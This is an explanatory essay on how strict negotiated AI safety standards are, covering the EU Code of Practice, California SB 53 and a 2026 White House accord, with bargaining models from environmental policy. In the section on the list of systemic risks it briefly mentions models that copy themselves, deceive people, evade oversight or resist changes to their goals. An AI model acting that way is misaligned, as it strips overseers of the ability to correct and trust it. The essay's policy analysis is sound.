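# How strict negotiated AI safety standards are, and whether they spur innovation

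## What are negotiated AI safety standards, and what makes one strict?

A negotiated AI safety standard is a set of safety requirements for AI companies that those companies help negotiate, usually with governments. Outside experts often draft the text. Most of the attention goes to frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. The standards typically require developers to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, protect the model's files from theft, and report incidents to a public office.

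A company that helps write its own safety rules has an incentive to make its current practices the standard. But it also knows better than any ministry what its engineers could do if required. So it isn't clear in advance how strict a negotiated standard will be, or whether it will lead anyone to invent safer techniques. The answer depends largely on what "strict" means.

### The forms such standards take

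In the European Union, AI safety standards are negotiated under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act puts broadly worded duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from developers and civil society. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments that a developer can sign and then use to demonstrate compliance, although signing is not conclusive proof. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act some other way, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

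California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with its own frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The statute (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) lists ten topics for the framework but doesn't set a required level of safety for any of them. The law belongs among negotiated standards because the companies supply most of the content.

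The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the end of September 2026, has no statute behind it. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The text, in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open that lawmakers might later turn these steps into law.

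Another kind, consensus standards, comes from bodies such as CEN and CENELEC in Europe and ISO worldwide. CEN and CENELEC circulate a draft to national members and stakeholders for comment, then normally hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary shortcut for AI, under which they skip the vote if the comment stage goes well and leave the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced their first standard in support of the AI Act, which covers quality management. Once the Commission has reviewed such a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, gives 14 October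 2026 as the date this presumption takes effect for EN 18286. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the standard as mainly for companies that sell high-risk AI systems, so it is an example of a consensus standard but does little to govern frontier models. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a companion standard on AI risk management as still in development.

These forms influence one another. A California framework has to describe how the developer takes national and international standards into account, and signatories of the EU Code may be able to rely on international standards that address the same issues. A clause that a technical committee agreed on for its own reasons can therefore gain legal weight elsewhere.

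### The parts of stringency

A standard's stringency is how much it demands beyond what a developer would do without it. That depends on the threshold the standard sets, but also in large part on clauses that look administrative.

The EU Code requires developers to put a lot of effort into measuring risk but largely lets them choose how much risk to tolerate. Signatories must test their models with methods that are at least state of the art (roughly, the best techniques now available). Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as the text of Commitment 4 shows in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code. The developer must define measurable tiers of risk, include at least one tier that the model has not reached, add a safety margin and justify the whole arrangement.

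Standards differ in which risks and which companies they cover. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain types. Smaller harms spread over many incidents don't count, however large their total. The EU Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. California's definition has no counterpart to the last. SB 53 applies in full only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies meet these conditions. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who chaired the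 Code's drafting assumed that its safety chapter would cover 5 to 15 developers, and warned that a fixed computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

The more precisely a standard is worded, the less room a developer has to argue about whether it has complied. The Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident range from two days (for a major disruption of critical infrastructure) to fifteen, and it is easy to tell whether a company has met them. Other requirements in the Code depend on the word "appropriate", which under its glossary can mean ordinary best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative than either. The White House accord refers to "robust" internal controls but doesn't define the term. A tough regulator could interpret vague wording strictly, but no regulator enforces the accord, so the companies interpret it themselves.

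Outside checking varies just as widely. A California developer must describe its approach to third-party assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part, but there is no minimum, so a company could comply by reporting almost no outside involvement. The accord goes further on paper because each signatory promises an independent assessment, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

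Penalties make it expensive to break a requirement. According to Brookings, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full law. One such fine would hardly deter a company from a profitable release, but several violations or the embarrassment of a public case might. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled. A recall could cost a frontier developer far more than a fine under SB 53.

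Updating matters because the technology moves fast, and two standards that look identical when they take effect can diverge later. Signatories of the EU Code must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and a benchmark like "state of the art" rises automatically as techniques improve. California also requires a yearly review, but each company reviews a document it wrote itself, and may rewrite it, even to make it weaker, if it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days.

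Exceptions can undo a strict requirement, as the EU Code's rule on outside evaluation shows. A developer must bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them deep access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards if one exists. It must also give them enough time, with a suggested minimum of 20 business days for most tests. These requirements are strict, but they lapse if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The reference model can be any model that was on the market before the Code came out, provided the developer knows it well and has no other grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

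In a hypothetical example, a developer releases ten models in a year, and eight qualify as similarly safe. Outside evaluators test only the other two, for a total of 40 business days. A rule requiring five days of outside testing for every model would cover all ten and take 50 days. Its minimum is lower, but it requires more testing overall. It would also catch cases where the developer has misjudged which models are similar. It may not improve safety more, however, because if the eight really are harmless variants, 40 days of testing on the two that matter may be more useful.

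The Code exempts a model from every security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But each time somebody releases a stronger open model, more closed models become exempt, even though nobody has amended the Code.

### Strict compared with whom

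The same requirement can be a heavy burden for one company and no burden for another. Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' provisions for auditing and found that one framework includes regular independent security audits, others never mention audits, and some developers have no public framework. A rule requiring developers to publish a framework and have it audited would change a great deal for those without one, but hardly anything for the developer whose framework already includes regular audits.

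Let x_i be the level of safety that developer i would choose without the standard, and let s be the level that the standard requires. If s is greater than x_i, the standard binds developer i and requires an improvement of s − x_i. Otherwise, it requires no improvement.

A standard's strictness can be compared with four levels: the weakest developer's practice, typical practice, the best current practice, and anything beyond that. For example, five developers might choose safety levels of 0, 2, 3, 3 and 6 on their own, measured on some scale.

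| Where the standard sits | s | Developers it binds | Total improvement demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest developer's practice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical practice | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Best current practice | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Beyond best current practice | 7 | 5 | 21 |

A standard at 6 is four times as demanding in total as one at 3, but it requires nothing new of the leading developer, and the other four can meet it by copying what the leader already does. Only a standard above 6 requires something that no developer does today, and even then the technique may already exist in a laboratory or a research paper. A standard is technology-forcing when no existing technique can meet it, or when existing techniques can meet it only at prohibitive cost.

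Real cases are messier because safety has many dimensions, and a developer can lead on security while lagging on testing. Nobody observes x_i directly either. Once a rule is in force, or even expected, what a company does is no longer evidence of what it would have done without the rule. x_i can also fall. A developer under commercial pressure may want to drop a safeguard it adopted voluntarily, and a standard that required no change from it last year then begins to bind. This is the main way a duty to follow one's own framework, as in California, can have force. It holds a company to its earlier plans when it would now prefer to do less, at least until it publishes a new framework.

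### Results, techniques and procedures

Standards also differ in what they require. A design standard requires a particular technique, a performance standard sets a result but leaves the method open, and a process standard requires a company to plan, assess, document or report without setting a result.

SB 53 and EN 18286 are mostly process standards. So is the accord, except for a promise that models will not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which describes a result but includes no test for it.

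The security rules in the EU Code combine design and performance standards by pairing each objective with a listed measure. For example, to prevent unauthorised access to a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) in storage and transit, the Code lists encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys stored on a dedicated security chip. A developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice to the EU's AI Office.

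One requirement is close to a pure performance target. Signatories must set a security goal that covers, among others, attackers outside any government. The glossary describes these attackers as a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. Developers can largely choose how to keep such a team out, and a hired team of that size could in principle test whether they have succeeded. Many of the gravest AI risks have no comparable test because the event is rare or has never happened, which is a large part of why drafters resort to process standards. A process standard can ensure that a company looked for a danger, but whether the danger then shrinks depends on what the company does next.

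### What developers do in response

Suppose a rule requires developers to stop users from getting weapons instructions out of a model. A developer might install a filter that a competitor already uses. It might make that filter cheaper, or make it more selective so that it no longer blocks legitimate biologists. It might invent a method that works better than any filter. Or it might evade the rule, lawfully or not, by testing the model too weakly to reveal its dangerous knowledge or by keeping the model under the size threshold. Brookings reports a concern that companies will avoid SB 53's requirements by training models just below 10^26 operations or arranging their affairs to stay under the revenue threshold.

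Safety innovation means a new technique that lowers risk further, or reaches the same level of risk at lower cost. A cheaper filter or a better method counts. Adopting an existing technique does not, though adoption can save more lives than invention and may be all that matters to a regulator who wants less risk this year. Samwald and colleagues take a similar view in the Code's preamble, where achieving equal or better safety by more efficient means qualifies as an advance in the state of the art. They also count targeted methods that remove a danger while leaving useful abilities intact, and concede that these take more technical effort than blunt ones.

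Innovation in safety is different from innovation in capability. A rule that delays the release of a stronger model may slow innovation in capability while speeding up work on safeguards. The reverse can also happen. Making a model weaker lowers the risk but involves no new safety technique. A workable test for safety innovation is whether, at the same level of capability, the risk has fallen or the same protection now costs less.

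Some research passes that test and also advances capability. Evaluators under the EU Code have to draw out everything a model can do, using extra computing time, additional tools and further training, because an evaluation that misses an ability will understate the danger. Better ways of drawing out hidden abilities make evaluations more reliable, and may also help developers get more out of their products.

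## What decides how strict a standard the parties will agree to?

A company agrees to a safety requirement when refusing would leave it worse off. How strict a standard it will accept therefore depends on what it expects to happen if the talks fail.

### The threat of a law

The basic model comes from pollution policy. Segerson and Miceli (1997) set out its core result in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. With a single firm, some agreement always leaves both the regulator and the firm better off, and the firm generally agrees to clean up more when a law is more likely. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) asked whether such agreements are good or bad for the environment, and their answer depends largely on the law that might follow if there is no agreement.

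A simplified case with invented numbers shows why. Let a be the safety that a developer provides beyond what it would do anyway. Providing it costs the developer a², so each extra unit costs more than the last. The benefit to the public is proportional to a. If the talks fail, there is a probability p that the legislature passes a law requiring a = 10. If it doesn't, the developer provides nothing extra.

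Without an agreement, the developer's expected cost is p × 10², or 100p. It will accept any a up to 10√p, because a² is then at most 100p. If the regulator waits for the law, it expects 10p units of safety on average, so it will accept any a of at least 10p. Because p lies between 0 and 1, √p is never smaller than p, so there is always a level both sides can accept.

| Probability of the law (p) | Least the regulator accepts (10p) | Most the developer accepts (10√p) | Nash bargaining |
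|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.2 |

The parties have room to bargain because each extra unit of safety costs the developer more than the last. At p = 0.5, waiting for the legislature means an equal chance of a safety level of 0 or 10, which costs the developer 50 on average. Promising 5 for certain gives the public the same average safety but costs only 25, and the two sides can bargain over the 25 saved. If every unit of safety cost the same, there would be no saving, and the range of standards both sides would accept would shrink to the single point 10p.

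Bargaining power decides where in the range they agree. A developer that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose 10p, and a regulator that can make one will demand 10√p. The last column of the table uses Nash bargaining, a standard formula that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which puts the agreement roughly in the middle. In practice, the side that can wait longer often has more power. A developer that is free to release its model during the talks is in no hurry, but one that needs permission first may be desperate to settle.

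The threat matters more than the bargaining in this example. The worst deal a regulator could strike at p = 0.5 is 5, which is better than the best deal available at p = 0.1. AI companies know this, which is one reason they lobby over bills as well as negotiate over standards.

Raising the safety level benefits the public only up to a point. Suppose each unit of safety is worth 12 to the public. Benefits minus costs are then 12a − a², which is greatest at a = 6. At p = 0.5 the parties could agree on 6, but they could also settle on 5. At p = 0.1 they can't get beyond 3.2. Segerson and Miceli reached a similar conclusion in their model, where the ideal level is possible but not guaranteed if a law is likely enough.

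The strictness of the threatened law matters as well as its probability. A law requiring 20 with probability 0.25 gives the same average safety as a law requiring 10 with probability 0.5, and the regulator's minimum is 5 in both cases. But the developer would accept up to 10 to avoid the first law and only 7.1 to avoid the second, because meeting a requirement of 20 would cost it 400. Developers may therefore agree to a stricter standard under the threat of an unlikely but severe law than under the threat of a likely but mild one, provided they believe the legislature might pass the severe law.

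All of this assumes that both sides agree on p and that neither minds risk for its own sake. It also assumes that the regulator cares about safety and ignores the developer's costs, that the developer keeps its promise, and that the promise rules out the law.

If the developer thinks p is 0.1 while the regulator thinks it is 0.5, the developer will offer at most 3.2, the regulator will demand at least 5, and the talks will fail. If a law may follow anyway, the developer gets less in return for signing and will offer less. The text of the White House accord, for example, doesn't rule out later legislation.

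The example also has only one developer. With several, each would like the others to make the concessions that avert legislation. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely, but it needn't prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must reach a joint emissions target or face a tax, and found that a subgroup of firms still has an incentive to take part. A firm has good reason to stay if its withdrawal would trigger the tax for everyone, itself included. A few firms can then meet the target while their competitors do nothing, so we can infer little from an industry's strict target about what any particular company must do.

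### Developers that want a stricter rule

So far the developer has wanted the lowest requirement it could get. But a company can gain by supporting a rule that costs its competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a testing requirement costs a large developer $5 million a year and a smaller competitor $40 million. If the competitor withdraws a product and the large developer earns an extra $20 million from that product's customers, the large developer comes out $15 million ahead.

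A safety leader has a similar incentive. In the earlier example of five developers, a standard at 6 imposes costs on the other four but not on the leader. A standard at 7 imposes costs on all five, so the leader's support is much less certain.

In *For Safety or Profit?* (2020), the Princeton political scientist Rebecca Perlman used a formal model and evidence on American pesticide regulation, and found that companies sometimes seek stricter rules even on their own products. When a patent on a pesticide expires, other manufacturers can sell the same chemical cheaply. If the regulator bans it, farmers have to switch, and some will buy the original company's newer, patented product. According to Perlman's summary of the article, the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2002 for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had once patented and sold exclusively.

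To see whether this was part of a wider pattern, Perlman tracked changes from 1996 to 2015 in "tolerances", the legal limits on how much pesticide residue may remain on food. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after she accounted for each chemical's main safety characteristics. Her records of petitions showed that companies had lobbied for tighter limits on their own less profitable products. She also found from Congressional testimony that innovative companies had historically pushed for procedures that made it easier to take old chemicals, and their generic versions, off the market.

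The most persuasive evidence is the petitions in which companies requested tighter limits on their own products. An older chemical might face tighter limits because scientists have had longer to discover its dangers, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule that out. The petitions are harder to explain that way.

Carolina Moehlecke (2021), in the unpublished draft *Global regulatory agreements and corporations*, looked for the same pattern in three conventions on hazardous chemicals. The Basel Convention covers waste disposal, the Rotterdam Convention requires countries to give informed consent to imports, and the Stockholm Convention bans or restricts a list of long-lasting pollutants. Moehlecke measured how many days each of 190 countries took to sign and to ratify each convention. Stockholm, the strictest, was the fastest to be both signed and ratified, although it should have been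 the slowest if companies resist strict rules. Countries with more chemical patents relative to the size of their economies also joined the conventions sooner, though this link was much weaker for ratification than for signature.

She then searched companies' filings with the US financial regulator from 2001 to 2020 for mentions of the Stockholm Convention. Of the 37 companies that mentioned it, 17 said enough for her to classify their views. Seven treated the convention as an opportunity or at least a positive factor, and ten treated it as a risk or a cost. The seven favourable companies included all four that held more than a tenth of the patents in their industry, as well as two that held hardly any.

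These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. The three treaties were adopted over twelve years and differ in many ways besides their effect on chemical companies. The sample of 17 companies is small and odd, since it includes a bank and several electricity suppliers.

The companies may also have supported the convention because, though strict on paper, it demanded little that they weren't already doing. Dow Chemical, one of the firms with many patents, said in a 2003 filing that it backed the convention and that the convention didn't require it to phase out any current product. The United States had already restricted or banned all twelve of the substances first listed, and the patents on them had expired long before.

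The same industry was much less willing to accept strict rules that threatened a new product. *Transnational Corporate Interests and Global Environmental Governance*, an essay on two treaty negotiations, sets out to explain why producers accepted a phase-out of the old pollutants but were reluctant to accept strict rules on trade in genetically modified organisms. By then many of the same firms were in both businesses. A company's position on strictness can therefore depend on which of its products a clause affects.

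AI has no close equivalent to an expiring patent, but the nearest thing to a generic pesticide is probably a freely downloadable model that does much of what last year's paid models did. A developer that loses sales to such models could gain from strict rules on releasing them, even if those rules don't address the most serious risks. The developer might also invent a safeguard partly to persuade the regulator to require every developer to use it, which is the idea behind the economist Steven Puller's model of strategic innovation.

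### Participation against depth

Governments can force companies on their territory to obey a law, but nobody can force a government to join a treaty or a company to sign a voluntary accord. Such agreements have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer staying in to leaving. The economist Scott Barrett worked out what follows from this in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

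If each of ten countries can make an effort that costs it 4 and benefits every country, including itself, by 1.5, a country acting alone would lose 2.5, so none does. If all ten agree to make the effort, each gains 15 − 4 = 11, but a country that leaves would gain 13.5 from the other nine's efforts. Countries therefore keep leaving until only three remain. Each member then gains just 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, but none leaves, because the other two would then lose by continuing and would stop as well. The seven countries outside the agreement each gain 4.5 without making the effort.

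*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a review of this theory for climate policy, reports that under a common set of mathematical assumptions, at most three countries will join an agreement, as in the example. Coalitions can be larger when countries also choose how much to invest in technology and how long the agreement lasts.

Negotiators can attract more members by requiring less of each. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett's prediction as a choice between broad but shallow agreements and deep but narrow ones. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, attributed this trade-off to the difficulty of punishing countries that stay out. The more a treaty requires, the more a country saves by staying out, and the heavier the penalty needed to keep it in. But heavy penalties also hurt the countries that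 impose them, so the threat isn't credible. As a result, cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good.

So full participation doesn't prove that a treaty has succeeded. Barrett argued that even when every country joins, members can free-ride by all doing too little. That may still be the best available outcome. In later work, Barrett slightly relaxed the usual assumption about how rational countries are, and found that they will often do better with the broad and shallow treaty. Companies also have a more self-interested reason to want broad participation. Moehlecke cites experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz in which voluntary standards reduced people's demand for tougher public rules, as long as enough companies took part. In the earlier example, signing up many companies to a weak standard can therefore lower p.

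Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off between broad membership and strict rules depends on requiring the same thing of every member. He began with an earlier model in which eleven states, ordered from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on a single limit. If only the five most willing states are members, the third state's preferred limit wins. If all eleven are members, the sixth state's preferred limit wins, so admitting the more reluctant states weakens the rule.

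Gilligan then let the states negotiate a separate limit for each member, and the trade-off disappeared. A reluctant state could join with a modest commitment without weakening anyone else's, so excluding it only lost its contribution.

California's SB 53 has some of this flexibility because each large developer writes its own framework. One developer's weak framework doesn't oblige another to weaken its own. But a company with a strict framework may come under commercial pressure from one with a lax framework. Barrett's problem is also less severe for a domestic law like this, since a developer can't escape the law by declining to sign.

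### Who has the final say

The decision rule determines whose consent a standard needs. Suppose the strictest standards that five developers would accept rather than walk away are 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale of strictness. Under unanimity, the standard can't exceed 1, because the first developer would veto anything higher. Under a majority vote that binds everyone, it can reach 5, since three of the five would accept that level. Requiring a larger majority lowers this limit.

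An independent drafter doesn't need anyone's consent to write a number down. If signing is voluntary, though, companies can respond by staying away.

| Level the drafter chooses | Developers that sign | Total extra safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |

If safety adds up across companies, as pollution cuts do, a drafter who wants the largest total should choose a standard of 4 and let the most reluctant developer stay out. But if a single careless developer can cause a disaster, a standard of 1 that every developer accepts could be worth more than a standard of 4 with one developer outside.

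Voting has the same weakness between countries. Gilligan pointed out that a state outvoted on a treaty can refuse to sign it, unlike a district outvoted in a national legislature, which must still obey the law. Climate negotiators have worked by consensus since the 1990s. After the Paris Agreement, Barrett (2015) asked in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* whether 195 states had agreed only because the text required so little of them.

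Independent drafters wrote the EU Code of Practice, and the statute behind it binds developers whether or not they sign. In the example, this raises the strictest standard each developer would accept, because refusing to sign no longer frees it from the obligation. The drafters still had to worry about losing signatories, but less than if the Code had stood alone.

### What only the companies know

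Regulators have to decide how strict a standard to set without knowing what it will cost or whether engineers can meet it, and companies know more about both. Perlman's book *Regulating Risk* (2023) argues that regulators commonly depend on companies for information, and that this problem may be even worse in international bodies than in national agencies.

A company can exaggerate its costs to get a weaker standard, but in the first example this works only if it makes legislators less willing to pass the law. If a developer claims that safety costs 2a² instead of a², the claimed cost of complying with the law also doubles, so the strictest standard it should be willing to accept is still 10√p. But if the claim lowers p from 0.5 to 0.3, the range of possible agreements drops from between 5 and 7.1 to between 3 and 5.5. Claims about feasibility work similarly, because a legislature that believes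 a level of 10 is impossible may draft a law requiring only 6.

Being unprepared can also help a party get easier terms. Harstad describes climate talks in which a country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, and so ends up with a tighter limit. Countries that invested less find the agreement expensive and hold out for easier terms. An AI developer with weak safeguards could likewise argue that a strict standard would be expensive to meet, and its claim might be true.

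*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) presents a model in which more competition makes the problem of companies' exaggerations worse. A regulator must decide whether to approve a new technology, and only the firms know how good it is. Firms with no existing business earn nothing unless the regulator approves, so they recommend approval whenever they expect to profit, and the regulator learns little from them. The regulator learns more from the established firm, which has an existing business to lose. But that firm recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market, which becomes less likely with more competitors.

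As the number of firms grows, the regulator therefore gets less information it can trust and approves less often. A regulator that mainly fears harm ends up approving almost nothing. Callander and Li give the example of FM radio in the 1930s. RCA, which dominated AM radio, told the American regulator that FM would cause interference, and the regulator cited these fears when it imposed restrictions that held FM back for years.

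Whether private information leads to lax or strict rules depends on what the informed company sells. RCA used such information to get strict rules on a rival technology, and the pesticide companies used it to get strict rules on their own old products.

Callander and Li mention advanced AI as an example of where their model applies, because a mistake could be serious and hard to reverse. But they exclude cases where firms can give the regulator hard evidence about outcomes, and outside testing of AI models can supply some of that evidence. An evaluator with full access can test whether a safeguard stops a particular attack, although this won't reveal what the safeguard cost to develop or what a stricter one would cost.

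### Does negotiation always end at the lowest common denominator?

Negotiated standards end up at the level that suits the least willing party when four conditions hold, although a common complaint is that they always end up at this lowest common denominator. Every party must be able to veto the text, the text must require the same of everyone, a party must lose nothing by refusing, and the reluctant party must gain nothing else from the deal that would make up for a stricter rule.

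If any of these conditions fails, the result can be stricter. A majority can outvote the least willing party if the vote binds everyone, and when parties make separate commitments, one party's reluctance doesn't lower the requirements on the others. Payments can help win over a reluctant country, although Barrett found that they do little unless the parties can also enforce the agreement. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined payments to poorer countries with a threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out.

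Even where every party has a veto, the lowest common denominator depends on how likely a law is. In the first example, a developer would accept at most 1 if the chance of a law were one percent, but up to 7.1 if it were 50 percent. A unanimous agreement among developers who all expect a law could easily be stricter than a majority decision among developers who don't.

Negotiation can also produce no agreement at all, which is a weaker result than the lowest common denominator. Five companies might all be willing to accept some modest requirement and still fail to agree, because they and the regulator disagree about what the legislature will do or because each company is waiting for the others to sign.

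Among the AI standards described earlier, the White House accord comes closest to meeting the conditions for the complaint, because it is one text for six companies and each was free to refuse. The EU Code meets far fewer of them, because independent drafters wrote it and a statute backs it. On this reasoning, the Code should demand considerably more than the accord does from a developer that would rather do little.

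## How strict did real AI safety standards come out of negotiation?

This kind of bargaining is easiest to see in the EU Code, because its drafters published three drafts before the final text, with notes on what they had changed and why. The American record is less detailed, but readers can still compare what a legislature passed with what a governor would sign.

### How the drafters worked

The Commission put thirteen independent experts in charge of four working groups, three of which dealt with safety. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out in November, after a consultation that drew nearly 430 submissions. It contained little detail and many open questions for the participants. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed in December with much more detail. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues'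 *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared in March, after 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. The drafters missed their 2 May deadline, and the final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's duties for these models took effect.

The safety part had 19 commitments in December, 16 in March and 10 in July. This drop is a poor measure of strictness because the drafters merged many of the commitments. Tracking particular requirements across the three texts is more useful.

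The drafters' notes are the best evidence of why each requirement changed, but they refer to "providers" and "stakeholders" and hardly ever name a company. Drafters who want broad support also have a reason to present every change as a response to feedback.

### Outside evaluation before release

The November draft committed developers to "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. It didn't define "sufficient", so it was unclear what testing would meet the requirement. The drafters also asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

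According to the notes in the December draft, developers still objected that there were too few mature evaluators, that the testing could be onerous and unnecessary, and that it might become a system where companies need permission to release a model. Some respondents wanted outside testing to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted it stricter than in November.

In the December text, the drafters narrowed the duty to use outside assessors. A developer needed them only if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself, or if it couldn't provide sufficient evidence that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. If it searched in good faith and found no one, it could rely on its own tests. It could also reject the assessors' conclusions if it recorded the disagreement. In return, the drafters specified who counts as a qualified assessor and what access an assessor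 should get. But the rule had an obvious weakness, because the developer made the first judgement about whether its own evidence was sufficient.

The March draft instead required a developer to get an outside assessment of every systemic risk it had identified, unless the model was "safely derived" from another or at least as safe as one already on the market. A model counted as similarly safe only if the developer foresaw no new ways for it to cause harm, it scored no higher than the comparison model on tests of dangerous capabilities, and it had no additional capabilities. The developer had to use its best efforts to find evaluators, for example through a public call open for at least two weeks. If it found nobody, it had to count the missing assessment as an extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

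Developers won some concessions in the same draft. The duty would start only in November 2025. Developers could turn away an evaluator who wouldn't agree to protect their trade secrets, even if that left them with no evaluator. The drafters also assured them that they wouldn't have to use the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, as their evaluator.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, disliked much of the March draft but welcomed this change for making it harder for developers to excuse themselves. There had been talk of removing the requirement altogether, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), but the final text kept it mandatory, with the exemptions described earlier.

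So this requirement became weaker in December and stronger again in March. Whether it ended up stricter than in November depends on how a regulator would have read "sufficient". The regulator might have accepted a few days of friendly testing or insisted on thorough tests of every release.

Some rules on research after release also became looser, while others became stricter. In December, developers had to give outside researchers "non-restrictive" access to released models, with a suggested target of granting it within 30 days. By March, ordinary access through a programming interface was enough, and developers could set stricter entry criteria for more sensitive versions of a model. But the March draft also required free research credits and access to versions without certain safeguards, and it cut the maximum wait before researchers could publish from 60 days to 30 in most cases.

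### The list of systemic risks

The November draft listed six risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The December draft listed five and the March draft listed four, which the final text kept.

The drafters moved one of the two items that disappeared, automated AI research (where models speed up the development of other models), into the entry on loss of control. That entry grew from one line in November to a paragraph in March, covering models that copy themselves, deceive people, evade oversight or resist changes to their goals. The March version gives developers a much better idea of what to look for.

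Removing discrimination from the list of named risks made the Code less strict. The drafters said in March that some of the risks they had removed were serious but were better handled by other laws, including data protection law and the AI Act's own rules on AI systems. They also wanted the list to cover only risks specific to the most advanced models, which is how the Act defines systemic risk. That argument is reasonable, since a company can discriminate on a large scale with an ordinary model. But those other laws mostly govern particular uses of AI, personal data or online platforms, and the Code no longer requires frontier developers to examine discrimination as a named risk.

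Manipulation stayed on the list, but its definition became narrower and much easier to test. In November it included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation" of knowledge. By March it meant distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. Examples included fraud and the manipulation of powerful decision makers.

The drafters also tightened, then loosened, then tightened again the requirements for risks outside the list. Under the November draft, developers "may" identify further risks. The December draft committed them to considering several specific ones, while the March draft only listed some for "potential consideration". The final text requires developers to compile their own list of risks that the model could pose and work out which are systemic. Developers must therefore look beyond the named risks, even though the number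 of those fell to four.

### Performance indicators

The drafters originally planned to attach key performance indicators to the Code's measures to show whether a company had complied, possibly with more indicators for more severe risks. The December draft had dozens of them for the safety rules, most labelled only as "potential". One was that an external auditor had assessed the company's safety framework positively. Another was that the framework was as rigorous as those of other developers with similar risks.

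The March draft had no indicators, and the drafters told participants not to expect any in the final text. They explained that some people had read the indicators as compulsory, which was never the intention. At least in the rules on company governance, the draft replaced them with a general goal and some recognised ways to meet it, such as following ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management. A company that already follows one of the recognised standards can cite it to show that it meets the goal.

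Dropping the optional indicators removed numbers that an outsider could have checked, though it technically removed no obligation. For example, the December indicators called for developers to publish their reports on a model within five days of release, but in March they only had to publish "after" release.

The security requirements, by contrast, became stricter during drafting. In November, the drafters were still asking which cybersecurity standards should apply. By March they had set a minimum, the third of the security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The final text sets the target described earlier by describing the attackers instead of citing a level.

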